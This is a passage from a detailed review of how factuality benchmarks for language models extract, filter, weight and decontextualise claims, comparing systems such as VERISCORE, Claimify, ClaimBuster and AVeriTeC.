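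This seems to have happened rarely in Metropolitansky and Larson's data. They removed 9% of 6,490 sentences from one test because the sentences were either too ambiguous for Claimify or not proper statements, such as questions and lists of references. Improper statements made up 8% of the total, so only about 1% of the otherwise usable sentences were removed for ambiguity. Because the test excluded these sentences, Claimify's high accuracy against human labels does not reflect any mistakes it made in dropping them.

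### Who said it, or whether it is so

The sentence about the Hoover Dam's power supply contains two possible claims:

- Officials said last year that the dam supplies power to more than a million people.
- The dam supplies power to more than a million people.

The claim that officials gave a figure can be true even if the figure is wrong, and the figure can be right even if no official mentioned it.

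The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* treats an attribution as a fact about what someone said, even when the content is speculative. Ni and colleagues likewise count citing someone's words as verifiable. This rule helps prevent correct answers from being marked wrong. If an answer correctly reports that Ptolemy believed the Sun circled the Earth, an extractor that removed Ptolemy from the sentence would attribute a false astronomical claim to the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson's entailment requirement also implies that the attribution should be kept.

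But a model can follow this rule and still mislead readers. "Some experts say the dam is close to collapse" is true if any two experts have said so, and it will alarm a reader as much as a direct statement would. Because the experts are unnamed, the claim is also nearly impossible to refute, since a checker would have to show that no two experts ever said it. A benchmark that checks only the attribution measures whether a model reports sources accurately. To measure whether readers come away with true beliefs, the checker also has to verify what the sources said.

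One compromise is to extract both the attribution and the attributed claim when the writer clearly endorses the claim. Writers often use "according to officials" this way, to cite a source for a figure they accept. But the extractor then has to judge whether the writer endorses the claim, and the wording may not make this clear. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John "emphasized the support he received from executives", followed by "highlighting the importance of mentorship". Either John or the writer could have drawn the lesson about mentorship.

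Verbs and nouns that imply a claim is true make this harder still. Metropolitansky and Larson checked how a model broke down a sentence about "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed". The model had listed the constant speed of light as a separate fact, which they counted as an error because it turned one person's viewpoint into a general assertion. But "recognition", unlike "belief", normally implies that what is recognised is true, so the original sentence arguably also asserts that light's speed is constant.

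### Causes, evaluations and predictions

Causal statements are often specific but hard to verify. Ni and colleagues include causal claims among their categories of fact, and the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* has the model identify causal links before splitting a sentence so that it can preserve them. These links are easily lost in splitting. When one model broke down a passage about Google's policy of giving employees time for their own projects, it listed the policy and Gmail's popularity, but not that the policy had led to Gmail.

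Keeping the link makes the claim harder to check. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Evidence could confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that the victory strengthened the reputation. Three people judged this claim against search results, and each gave a different verdict. Song and colleagues were also unsure whether it described a single state or an event and two states, so they were not confident that it met their own definition.

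A fact-checker can check an evaluative statement only if they can supply a standard that the speaker left out. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* lists "Tesla is very successful" as unverifiable, although revenue and sales figures bear on it much as rankings bear on MIT's standing. Ni and colleagues' decisions on borderline cases are hard to reconcile. They accept a governor's remark that recent years had been "especially trying" for medical professionals, because data on workload and stress could support it. They lean towards rejecting another politician's description of a vaccination plan as an "outrageous breach of our federal law", because people interpret the law differently and the speaker cited no provision. Yet courts regularly decide whether a plan breaks the law, while a checker of the first remark would have to decide which data would count as "especially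 trying".

The definitions differ most clearly on statements about the future. Ni and colleagues allow specific predictions and pledges, and accept "We are finally going to fix the darn roads" as verifiable. Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators to reject speculation such as "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare". The first example is more definite than the second, but even a definite prediction can be hard to check. Suppose an answer says that the Hoover Dam will close for repairs in 2030. A checker today can confirm that officials have announced the closure, but not that it will happen. If the benchmark has only the labels "supported" and "unsupported", it may penalise a forecast that turns out to be right. Rewriting the claim as "Officials plan to close the dam in 2030" makes it checkable now, but adds an attribution that the answer may not contain.

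### List items that could be advice or fact

Language models often answer in bulleted lists, and a bullet read alone may not show whether it is a factual claim. Metropolitansky and Larson mention the item "Investing in renewable energy sources." It is advice, and an extractor should leave it out, if the list's introduction is "Here are some steps businesses should take". It would be a factual claim about the company if the introduction were "Here is what the company did last year".

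The extractor therefore needs the list's introduction as context. Claimify gives the model the five preceding sentences, which may not include the introduction if the list is long. VERISCORE's prompt for answers to questions provides the question and up to three preceding sentences. The question helps if it is about what a company did, but not if it calls for both facts and recommendations. Providing more preceding sentences would solve many of these cases, and Metropolitansky and Larson expect it to improve Claimify's results, particularly on long lists. However, the model would have to process more text for every sentence.

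An extractor can also mistake an introduction for a claim. "Climate change has had several significant economic effects, such as:" looks like a statement of fact, but Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines tell annotators not to count it if it only introduces the examples that follow. Otherwise the extractor would list a general claim along with the specific ones that support it.

### What VERISCORE's tests show

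Song and colleagues first tested whether VERISCORE extracted more claims from factual writing than from other kinds. They had GPT-4 answer 200 prompts in each of several domains. VERISCORE extracted an average of 0.03 claims per sentence from creative stories, 0.92 from ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, 2.08 from biographies and 2.31 from continuations of passages from non-fiction books. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so it extracted only about one claim from each.

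A method that excludes fiction should produce this ordering, and an exhaustive extractor would not. But the ordering doesn't show that the individual decisions were correct, because an extractor that missed half the facts in every domain would give the same one. Song and colleagues also read the claims that VERISCORE extracted from stories, and judged that 71% of those from GPT-4o's stories and 83% of those from stories by Google's small Gemma model could potentially be checked. VERISCORE should have excluded the rest, although stories are an unusually hard test and produce few claims.

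In VERISCORE's second test, the comparison with SAFE, annotators rarely preferred SAFE's lists. In 19 of the 26 judgements that favoured SAFE, the annotator found the choice difficult. All three annotators agreed on 99 of the 120 texts, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.77. People can evidently apply the criterion consistently, but it was VERISCORE's own, so the result doesn't show whether a benchmark should adopt it.

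One sample in the annotation task was a personal post about a geometry test. SAFE's list included the claims that the writer was in ninth grade and had never been good at maths, while VERISCORE's list contained no verifiable claims. A school record could easily show which grade the writer was in, but VERISCORE excludes such claims. Its prompt asks for facts that a checker can verify against external knowledge such as Wikipedia, so "verifiable" here means verifiable from public sources.

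### Verifiable in principle and verifiable with the available evidence

A claim is verifiable in principle if some possible evidence would settle it, and verifiable with a particular body of evidence only if that evidence settles it. For example, a claim about the writer's school grade is verifiable in principle, but not by a checker who has only Google.

The same gap appears in the 320 claims that Song and colleagues had people judge. VERISCORE's extractor had accepted all of them as verifiable, but 42% were inconclusive. For nearly all the inconclusive claims, the search results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim. For the rest, the search results conflicted.

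Some of the inconclusive claims should probably have been filtered out, such as "Martha had passed away", which doesn't identify Martha. Others were specific but obscure, or joined facts that no single page connected. One was about the intention of Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab to create positive behaviour change. The search results gave some indication that the lab existed, but did not mention this intention.

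Song and colleagues re-examined 15 of the inconclusive claims to find out whether better searching would help. Two were too vague to check, including one about archaeologists who found Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon". Reading the full web page instead of the short extract confirmed one claim, about Google's Angular software. Additional searches on the other 12 found only a weak contradiction of one, about batteries. The remaining 11 stayed unsettled, even though their wording was not the obvious problem. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the 42% reflects missing evidence and the difficulty of the claims, more than careless selection.

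A stricter definition would count a claim as verifiable only if the search settles it. On Song and colleagues' figures, this would leave 176 supported claims and 9 contradicted ones, raising precision from 55% (176/320) to 95% (176/185). Most of that improvement would be misleading, because when a language model invents a minor award or a meeting, there is usually no page that denies it. A benchmark that dropped every unsettled claim would therefore miss many of the fabrications it was meant to catch. VERISCORE instead treats unsettled claims as unsupported, which catches these fabrications but also penalises true statements about obscure subjects.

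### Looking up background before deciding

*ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) brings the two standards closer together by searching for background before deciding whether a statement is verifiable. Its rationale is that the text alone may not show what a statement is about. Its example is the tweet "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now". Without the background that Phineas and Ferb are cartoon characters, a system might classify this as a factual claim about two scientists. The example isn't decisive, because "would have" marks the sentence as hypothetical, and VERISCORE's prompt excludes hypotheticals without any search.

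ContextClaim works in four steps:

1. A program picks out the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the statement.
2. The system searches Wikipedia for each name and retrieves up to five candidate articles. It ranks them by a score that gives a weight of 0.8 to similarity with the whole statement and 0.2 to the match between the article's title and the name.
3. A language model condenses the best extracts into a summary of about 150 words.
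4. A second model reads the statement and the summary, and classifies the statement as verifiable or not.

Li and colleagues tested this on tweets about COVID-19 and on the political speeches used by Ni and colleagues. They compared several models with and without the summaries, both after training and when given only instructions or a few examples. With summaries by GPT-4o, accuracy improved in 13 of 20 comparisons, and the F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of the "verifiable" label, improved in 14.

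The largest gain from the summaries was for a trained version of Mistral, whose accuracy on the tweets rose from 60.6% to 72.6%. Without them, it did hardly better than labelling every tweet verifiable, which scores 59.4%. On the speeches, summaries lowered the same model's accuracy from 84.4% to 80.9%. The system found names to look up in 92% of the tweets but only 38% of the speech sentences, which probably explains part of the difference. The best result on the speeches was 86.5%, just above the 86.3% that Ni and colleagues had reached without any search.

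The errors suggest why the gains were uneven. An encyclopedia article can show that a person or place is real, but this doesn't make every statement about them checkable. The system received accurate information on Alaska's geography with the vague statement "Alaska made history this year", and wrongly classified the statement as verifiable. With summaries, Llama 3 missed 7 verifiable tweets instead of 23, but wrongly accepted 86 unverifiable ones instead of 71. RoBERTa, a smaller model that processes the statement and the summary separately before combining them, wrongly accepted 48 tweets with summaries and 63 without.

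Three annotators also rated the background summaries for 40 tweets on a scale from 1 to 3. GPT-4o's summaries scored 2.93 for relevance but only 1.62 for usefulness in deciding whether the tweet was verifiable.

Li and colleagues sorted statements written by people, most of whom were referring to real things. A factuality benchmark that adopted this approach would face another difficulty, because language models sometimes invent the people and organisations they write about. An invented scientist has no Wikipedia article, so a classifier that took a missing article as a sign that a statement was unverifiable would remove the fabrication before anyone checked it.

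## The view that only statements worth checking should be checked

A statement can be verifiable but not worth checking. *WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples "Water is wet" and "Cows drink water". On this view, an extractor should keep only check-worthy claims.

### Why some errors should count for more

Factual precision gives every claim the same weight, so a long answer can get its main point wrong and still score well. This is a better argument for checking only statements worth checking than cost is. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim on human verification, and money spent on "Water is wet" is wasted, but automatic checkers are much cheaper.

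Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 queries and then rewrite each answer so that its most important piece of information was wrong. One rewritten answer called Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache and changed nothing else. For questions with a single correct answer, these changes lowered the average FACTSCORE only from 82.6% to 76.6%. They also had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the query. Precision among the vital claims fell much further, from 72.8% to 48.7%.

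The advantage was small for open-ended requests such as biographies, where precision among vital claims fell from 82.7% to 75.4% and FACTSCORE from 83.6% to 78.8%. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical open-ended answer as vital, because there is no basis for deciding whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. The test also somewhat favours the new measure, because the same model selected both the fact to falsify and the vital claims. Its two selections probably matched more often than they would have if a human reader had picked the vital claims.

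Niwa and colleagues used human labels instead. Their annotators marked a claim as "Main" if it directly answered the question and "Sub" if it gave related information. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, the claim that it is free is Main, and the claim that the hospital may charge for treatment is Sub. Only 25% of the claims were Main. All six models tested as checkers were less accurate on Main claims than on Sub claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points, although the gap was statistically significant for only three. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but was less accurate on Main claims than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (67.0% compared with 70.7%), so overall accuracy alone would not show which of the two was better at checking direct answers.

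### ClaimBuster and the CheckThat! tasks

The idea of check-worthiness comes from political journalism, where fact-checkers can't keep up with what politicians say. Hassan, Arslan and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, estimate that researching and writing an article about one claim takes about a day. Their system, ClaimBuster, ranks the sentences in a debate so that fact-checkers can start with the most important ones.

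ClaimBuster's categories go back to Hassan, Li and Tremayne (2015), in *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates*, who had people sort sentences from US presidential debates into three classes:

- **Non-factual:** "But I think it's time to talk about the future."
- **Unimportant factual:** "Next Tuesday is Election Day."
- **Check-worthy factual:** "He voted against the first Gulf War."

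A sentence belongs to the last class if the general public would want to know whether it is true. Even the best coders mislabelled 14.9% of the hidden test sentences, and they made more of these mistakes when the unimportant factual class was involved.

By 2017 the project had labels for 20,617 sentences, of which 66% were non-factual, 10% unimportant and 24% check-worthy. Coders therefore considered about 30% of the factual sentences not worth checking. The final labels relied on 86 of the 374 coders, chosen because their answers to test sentences closely matched those of three experts. This made the labels more consistent, but also tied them to the experts' idea of what interests the public. Arslan, Hassan and colleagues later released 23,533 labelled statements for other researchers to use in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-Worthy Factual Claims*.

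ClaimBuster learns from these labels and gives each new sentence x a score:

score(x) = P(check-worthy | x)

Hassan and colleagues compared ClaimBuster's scores with the choices of professional fact-checkers in 21 primary debates before the 2016 election. Sentences that CNN checked had an average score of 0.433, compared with 0.258 for those it did not check. The figures for the fact-checking site PolitiFact were almost the same. The scores seem to have broadly agreed with the journalists' choices, but social issues made up about 9% of the professionals' fact-checks and only about 2% of the sentences that ClaimBuster scored at 0.5 or higher. Numbers and past-tense verbs were the most useful features for the classifier, so it may have done worse on topics that politicians discuss without statistics.

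CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks in which research teams test their systems on the same data, extended this work. In 2018, teams predicted which claims in a political debate fact-checkers should prioritise, in English and Arabic (*Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab*, 2018). In 2020, the organisers added tweets about COVID-19. The annotation guidelines in *Overview of CheckThat! 2020* (2020) describe a check-worthy claim as one that is probably false, of public interest or apparently harmful. In 2021, the tweets covered five languages. According to *Overview of the CLEF-2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* (2021), some labels came from professional fact-checkers and others from annotators who first answered questions such as "is it harmful?"

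Researchers who study language models have added two further criteria, obviousness and importance to the user's question.

| Criterion | Question for the annotator | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | Would the general public want to know whether this is true? | ClaimBuster, CheckThat! |
| Possible harm | Could the statement do damage? | CheckThat! |
| Uncertainty | Is the statement likely to be false? | CheckThat! 2020 |
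| Obviousness | Does everyone already know this? | Wang and colleagues, Joko and colleagues |
| Importance to the question | Does the answer depend on this claim? | Wang and colleagues, Niwa and colleagues, Wanner and colleagues |

The uncertainty criterion suits a newsroom, where fact-checkers want to find false statements, better than a benchmark, which is supposed to measure how common they are. Suppose that 18 of the 20 claims in an answer are true. If an extractor keeps only the four most doubtful claims, and these include both false ones, precision drops from 90% to 50%. The shorter list is good for finding errors, but its precision no longer estimates how much of the answer is true.

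### Check-worthiness labels in Factcheck-Bench

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to answers from ChatGPT. After splitting and rewriting the sentences, their annotators labelled each statement as a factual claim, an opinion, not a claim or something else, and decided whether it was worth checking. The guidelines exclude opinions and common knowledge "as obvious as *sun rises from the east*". Personal experiences also count as uncheckable, because no public evidence exists for them.

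However, Wang and colleagues doubt that the newsroom definition suits language models. Models make false statements sound plausible, so readers can't easily tell which statements need checking. The researchers therefore assume that people who ask a model a question want to know whether every factual claim in its answer is true.

Under this assumption, annotators judged 661 of 678 claims worth checking. Of the other 17, 16 were opinions and one was not a claim, so they rejected no factual claim as too obvious. A filter for verifiability would have produced the same list. Ordinary answers might give a different result, because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose answers that were full of facts and likely to contain errors.

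The annotators also rated how important each claim was to the answer. They put 419 claims in the top category, 227 in the middle and 32 at the bottom. These ratings distinguish between claims much better than the check-worthiness label does, but, as Niwa and colleagues point out, Factcheck-Bench reports them only as statistics and does not use them in scoring.

### How often real conversations contain check-worthy claims

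Joko and colleagues wanted to know how often people encounter check-worthy claims when they use ChatGPT for everyday tasks. They started with WildChat, a collection of more than a million real conversations, and removed those that were not in English or that involved maths or coding. They then drew a random sample of 3,000 conversations from the rest, containing 7,587 ChatGPT replies. Only 33.5% of the users' messages asked for information. Most of the others asked for help with tasks such as writing and editing.

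Two extractors, both running on GPT-4.1, listed the factual claims in the replies. A simple prompt by Huo, Arabzadeh and Clarke produced 31,108 claims, while VERISCORE's prompt produced 90,797, even though Song and colleagues had designed it to be selective.

Two of the paper's authors then labelled 100 claims from each extractor, each from a different conversation, and a third author settled disagreements. They defined a check-worthy claim as one that is worth checking and can only be verified with outside sources, which gives annotators little help with hard cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.67 for the simple prompt's claims and 0.58 for VERISCORE's. Given how often each annotator chose "check-worthy", this implies that they disagreed on about 16 and 20 of the 100 claims respectively. Annotators who had not helped to write the definition might have disagreed more. In the final labels, 40% of the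 simple prompt's claims and 64% of VERISCORE's were check-worthy.

From these labels, Joko and colleagues calculated a deliberately low estimate of the share of conversations with at least one check-worthy claim:

estimate = x × y

Here x is the share of labelled claims that were check-worthy, and y is the share of conversations in which the extractor found any claims. The formula treats each of these conversations as containing one claim. This gives 40% × 45.1% = 18% for the simple prompt and 64% × 79.0% = 51% for VERISCORE. The true shares should be higher, because the extractors found an average of 10 and 30 claims per conversation, and a conversation needs only one check-worthy claim to count. But x comes from only 100 claims, and sampling error alone could move the 51% by about seven points in either direction.

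For the higher estimates, two automatic classifiers labelled all 121,905 claims. One of them used a prompt based on the 2015 ClaimBuster study.

| | Simple prompt | VERISCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 31,108 | 90,797 |
| Conversations with any claim | 45.1% | 79.0% |
| Claims that people judged check-worthy | 40% | 64% |
| Conversations with a check-worthy claim, low estimate | 18% | 51% |
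| Conversations with a check-worthy claim, automatic estimates | 32–41% | 64–76% |

The top figure of 76% counts a claim as check-worthy if either classifier accepted it. This rule matched the human labels better than the alternatives, but only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48 for VERISCORE's claims. It also accepted 92% of those claims, and one accepted claim is enough for a conversation to count, so the 76% is close to the 79% of conversations that contained any claim. The figure therefore roughly measures how often VERISCORE extracts a claim.

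Changing the extractor affected the estimates more than changing the classifier did. Under the rule that produced the 76% figure, the simple prompt gives 41%. Under the strictest rule, the two figures fall only to 64% and 32%.

### Check-worthy claims in fiction

With the same rule, Joko and colleagues found check-worthy claims in 41% of replies to creative-writing requests when they used the simple prompt, and in 58% when they used VERISCORE. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who found only 0.03 claims per sentence of fiction when they tested VERISCORE.

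Much of the conflict may arise because one group counts claims per sentence and the other counts texts that contain at least one claim. A rate of 0.03 claims per sentence still meant about one claim per story. If these claims were scattered at random, about 63% of the stories would contain at least one (1 − e⁻¹). The real share is probably lower, because claims tend to cluster in some stories.

The texts also differ. Song and colleagues used prompts for stories, while "creative writing" in WildChat covers a wider range of requests. One user asked how English knights and samurai would realistically have dealt with each other in the 14th century, and ChatGPT's reply described the samurai's "Bushido code" as a historical fact, which a checker could look up. The two sets of replies came from different versions of ChatGPT. Joko and colleagues also ran VERISCORE's prompt on a newer model, gave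 it the earlier conversation as context and counted claims with a lenient classifier. Neither group tested its extractor on the other's texts, so we can't tell from the published figures how much each difference contributes.

The knights and samurai example shows why a benchmark shouldn't exclude all creative writing. A reader may come away with false beliefs about medieval Japan even if the encounter is clearly imaginary. An extractor would have to keep the background facts and drop the invented events, and someone would then have to decide whether an error about Bushido matters to a person who only wanted a story.

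### Who decides what is worth checking

Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automated Factchecking*, argue that this decision doesn't belong in claim detection. They developed a labelling scheme with Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and left importance out because they consider it subjective, dependent on context and constantly changing. Claims about the European Union, for example, became much more important in Britain after the 2016 referendum. Li and colleagues make a similar objection, adding that judgements of importance and harm differ between institutions, regions and cultures.

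Calling a claim trivial can be a political judgement. Full Fact tried a "trivial" label but dropped it because of sentences such as "The NHS is there for everyone", which one annotator might read as a platitude and another as a claim about the law. The final scheme has seven categories, including quantities, causes, laws and predictions. Annotators choose a category, and the researchers then convert that into "claim" or "not a claim".

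This scheme still relies partly on judgements of importance. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues based its categories largely on the claims that Full Fact had already chosen to check, most of which were statistical. They also expected professional fact-checkers to choose the most important claims later. A benchmark has no such step, and its score has to give each claim some weight.

Weighting claims equally is therefore also a value judgement. In Niwa and colleagues' data, supplementary claims outnumber direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so an unweighted score mostly measures accuracy on side information. Suppose an answer contains ten claims and only the one that directly answers the question is false. The answer scores 90% with equal weights, but 50% if that claim carries half the total weight.

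*Beyond Precision* makes the choice explicit when it measures recall. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question, r, and for how central it is to the topic, s. The importance of the fact is

α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

where the researchers choose α and β. A fact that is highly relevant but not central (r = 5, s = 1) counts as much as one that is central but irrelevant to the question (r = 1, s = 5) if α and β are equal, and three times as much if α is three times β. The formula makes it easy to see and change this preference, but it can't justify any particular setting. Wanner and colleagues likewise leave open where weights should come from, and suggest that they may have to reflect users' preferences and vary with the topic.

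Equal weights have the practical advantage that anyone can reproduce them without asking a model or an annotator which claims matter. A benchmark can keep this advantage by including every verifiable claim, labelling each by importance and reporting accuracy separately for each label, as Niwa and colleagues do. Readers who disagree with the labels can then use the unweighted score, which they couldn't do if the extractor had discarded claims rated unimportant.

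## Resolving references and supplying missing time, place and participants

Decontextualisation has to restore the information a sentence loses when it is taken out of context. A pronoun or a phrase such as "the company" no longer has a clear referent (linguists call this dependence on earlier text anaphora). Surnames and abbreviations become unclear, and the time, place or people involved may be missing. Extractors differ in what they restore. According to *TriQua*, SAFE concentrates on resolving pronouns and definite references, while VERISCORE concentrates on adding details of time and place.

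### What counts as a valid rewrite

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, defined the task in a form that later researchers have adopted. Take a sentence s and its context c, meaning the sentences before it. A rewritten sentence s′ is a valid decontextualisation of s if:

1. a reader can interpret s′ without any context, and
2. s′ without context has the same truth-conditional meaning as s has in c.

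A decontextualised sentence must be clear on its own and keep the original's truth-conditional meaning, which is what would have to be the case for the original to be true. "It was finished in 1936" fails the first condition because the reader can't tell what "it" refers to. If the original was about a different dam, "The Grand Coulee Dam was finished in 1936" meets the first condition but fails the second.

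The second condition deliberately leaves out implied meaning. In Choi and colleagues' example, Susan asks whether Croatia's football team has ever won the World Cup, and Jon replies that "their best result thus far" was reaching the 2018 final, where they lost. The rewrite has to name the team and the competition, but it doesn't have to add that Croatia has never won. The example isn't ideal, because that conclusion follows logically from Jon's answer and isn't just implied. A clearer example would be answering "Some of them do" when a user asks whether all the turbines at the Hoover Dam work. The answer suggests that others are broken, but it would still be true if they all worked.

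Choi and colleagues follow a long-standing distinction in linguistics between what a sentence states and what a listener infers from the speaker's choice of words. To preserve implied meaning, an extractor would have to guess the inference and turn it into an assertion. Leaving implied meaning out prevents a benchmark from marking an answer wrong for something it never stated, but a literally true answer can then mislead the user without losing points.

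### Six types of edit

Choi and colleagues sort the changes into six types:

| Edit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun or noun-phrase swap | Replaces an unclear reference | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" |
| Name completion | Expands a partial name or an acronym | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" |
| Removal of discourse markers | Deletes words that link to earlier text | A sentence about Alaska loses its opening "For instance" |
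| Bridging | Adds an implied detail to a noun phrase | "All fights" becomes "all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" |
| Global scoping | Adds a detail that applies to the whole sentence | The film *Shoplifters* won the Palme d'Or "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" |
| Addition | Adds optional background | "Charles Darwin" becomes "Charles Darwin, an English naturalist and biologist" |

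Some of these edits affect a fact-check more than others. A statement about all fights in one championship may be false of fights elsewhere, so the bridging phrase can change the verdict. Adding the year to the sentence about *Shoplifters* doesn't affect whether the film won its prize, although it would help a search engine. Removing "For instance" only makes the sentence read better. Optional additions can make a true sentence false, as a wrong description of Darwin would. Choi and colleagues examined 200 examples and found optional additions in 10%, global scoping in 7% and removed discourse markers in 3.5%.

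### How people rewrote Wikipedia sentences

Choi and colleagues hired 28 native English speakers in the United States to rewrite sentences from Wikipedia. The annotators saw the whole article and first decided whether the sentence could feasibly be rewritten. If it could, they made small changes, such as copying a few phrases from elsewhere in the article. Each sentence took about four minutes.

Of the 11,290 sentences in Choi and colleagues' training data, 60% needed edits to stand alone, 31% could stand alone already and 9% could not be rewritten to do so. One of the 9%, from an article about thermodynamics, is "The metals' ratios are even greater", which makes sense only after a comparison between melting ice and heating water. The 9% would probably be higher for ordinary text, because Choi and colleagues left out plot summaries, which annotators often can't rewrite, and chose their material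 so that simple edits would work for about 90% of it.

The annotators often disagreed about feasibility. Fleiss's kappa was 0.51 among experts but only 0.30 among the hired annotators. The hired annotators gave matching answers 85% of the time, but they called about 88% of sentences feasible, so they would often have agreed by chance, which kappa corrects for. Choi and colleagues note that some annotators had a loose idea of what "stand alone" means and tried to rewrite nearly every sentence.

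Annotators disagreed about a sentence in which Pollux begged Zeus to make his dead brother Castor immortal. Some thought it depended too much on the rest of the story, while two thought that adding "In Greek mythology" was enough.

Annotators who agreed that a rewrite was possible often worded it differently, and only about a third of individual edits matched an edit by another annotator. In one example, a sentence about a music video began with "It". One annotator replaced "It" with "We Don't Talk Anymore music video" and expanded "Puth" to "Charlie Puth". Another put the singer's full name in the description of the video and left the later "Puth" unchanged. Both versions are valid and would get the same verdict.

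Other differences matter more to a checker. For a sentence about where "the competition" took place, one annotator wrote "American Baking Competition", and another added that it was "a reality competition television series". The second version gives the checker an extra fact to confirm.

Rewrites can vary in wording and still be good. When four of the researchers reviewed 100 rewrites, they judged 89% to be correct and sufficiently clear. Because the wording varies, a benchmark can't measure the quality of a rewrite by comparing it with a single reference answer.

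### How models compared with people

Choi and colleagues tested two automatic rewriting methods. One was a program that only replaced references with longer mentions from earlier in the text. The other was T5, a Google language model, which they trained on rewrites by human annotators. In the table, precision is the share of a method's added words that also appear in the annotators' rewrites, and recall is the share of the annotators' added words that the method supplied.

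| | Sentences edited | Precision of added words | Recall of added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference replacement | 42% | 50% | 15% |
| T5 with 11 billion parameters | 61% | 69% | 31% |
| Human annotator | 77% | 64% | 49% |

The first program's low recall shows how much an extractor leaves out when it only resolves references. T5 rarely invented facts, and the words it added were usually right, but it left out many that people considered necessary. In a sample of 100, two of the researchers judged 67.5% of its rewrites correct and sufficient, compared with 78.5% of the human ones. The model relied heavily on the article's title, so it sometimes failed to clarify names other than the article's main subject.

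T5 was less useful for deciding whether a rewrite was feasible. It agreed with the annotators 89% of the time, but always answering "feasible" would have scored 88%.

Later models can do the task without special training, although the first of them tended to edit too much. In *Get the Gist?*, Kane and Schubert (2023) gave GPT-3.5 twenty examples and had it make one type of edit at a time. They judged 74.5% of its rewrites valid, compared with 87.5% of human ones. Most of the clear failures were pronouns or noun phrases that the model hadn't resolved. The model also changed sentences that needed no change. It edited 91% of sentences, while people edited 78%. On transcripts of telephone conversations, its rewrites were on average 34% longer than the originals, while people's were 8% longer.

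### Why other kinds of text are harder

Choi and colleagues chose Wikipedia after a pilot study in which news and literary texts were much harder to rewrite. Encyclopedia articles are written for a general audience, so they rely little on what readers already know. In news and stories, understanding one sentence can depend on a chain of earlier events, which a few copied phrases can't replace. Social media posts depend on who is talking to whom and what they already know, much of which may not appear in the text. Even within Wikipedia, annotators had more trouble with medical and mathematical articles.

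A language model's answer can resemble any of these. A generated biography reads much like a Wikipedia article, but a reply late in a long conversation may depend on something the user mentioned ten messages earlier. An extractor that receives only the latest answer can't restore that detail.

### Expressions that depend on when the text was written

Choi and colleagues kept "thus far" in the rewritten version of Jon's sentence because its meaning depends on when someone writes or reads the sentence, not on anything earlier in the article. Their definition assumes that the reader of the rewrite shares the time, place and culture of the original, in which case "thus far" means the same in both versions.

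A fact-checker can't make this assumption. If Croatia won a later World Cup, a checker who read the claim afterwards would find it false, although it was true when Jon said it. "Currently" and "last year" cause the same problem, as does the present tense in "The town has 4,000 inhabitants". Place can also be missing. "The government has raised the retirement age" doesn't name the country, which a model may have left out because the user had already mentioned living there. A sentence can therefore meet both of Choi and colleagues' conditions and still be an underspecified claim.

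One remedy is to put every missing detail into the claim. *CommunityFact* (2026), a benchmark built from social media posts, instructs its extractor to write for a reader with no knowledge of the post. Each claim must include any country, organisation, date, place or measure needed to identify what it is about, and can't use a phrase such as "the video" to refer to something in another claim. If no claim satisfies the rules, the extractor returns an empty list.

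*TriQua* keeps such details attached to the claim but separate from its core. For example, it splits a sentence about France's population into a basic fact (France has a population of 64.5 million) and two qualifiers (the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments). The checker then marks which parts are wrong, so the sentence scores 2/3 instead of 0 if only the year is wrong. In a test on ChatGPT biographies, scoring the parts separately reduced the average gap between automatic and human scores from 9.2 to 8.2 percentage points. But a population figure isn't true or false without a date, so it is hard to justify giving credit for the number when the year is wrong.

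### Date, speaker and place in AVeriTeC

A third option is to store the details in separate fields next to the claim. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) did this for 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Earlier datasets included claims such as "unemployment is rising" with no country or date. To avoid this, annotators read the fact-checkers' article about each claim, reworded the claim if necessary, and recorded its date, speaker, source and most relevant location. The speaker is whoever made the claim, such as a politician giving an interview, and the source is whoever published it, such as the newspaper that printed the interview.

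Under the guidelines, annotators reword only what these fields can't clarify, and when in doubt they leave the claim unchanged. When a Nigerian presidential candidate says that "we" have 21 million young people out of work, annotators replace "we" with "Nigeria". "Israel already had 50% of its population vaccinated" can stay as it is, because the date field supplies the missing time. If a claim is too vague to investigate, annotators use the more specific version that the fact-checkers examined. For instance, they add "in COVID-19 deaths per 1 million population" to the claim that Florida is doing five times better than New Jersey.

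For the date field, annotators record when the claim first appeared, which may be well before the fact-checkers' article. They turn an imprecise date into the earliest possible one, so "February 2017" becomes 1 February 2017. If they can't find a date for the claim, they use the article's date.

The date also determines which evidence counts, since the annotators' search tool showed only pages published before it. Sometimes the date settles the verdict, as in the guidelines' example of a claim, published in September 2020, that aliens made contact with Earth in March 2021. Between 5% and 6% of the answers that annotators collected as evidence came from these fields and not from a document.

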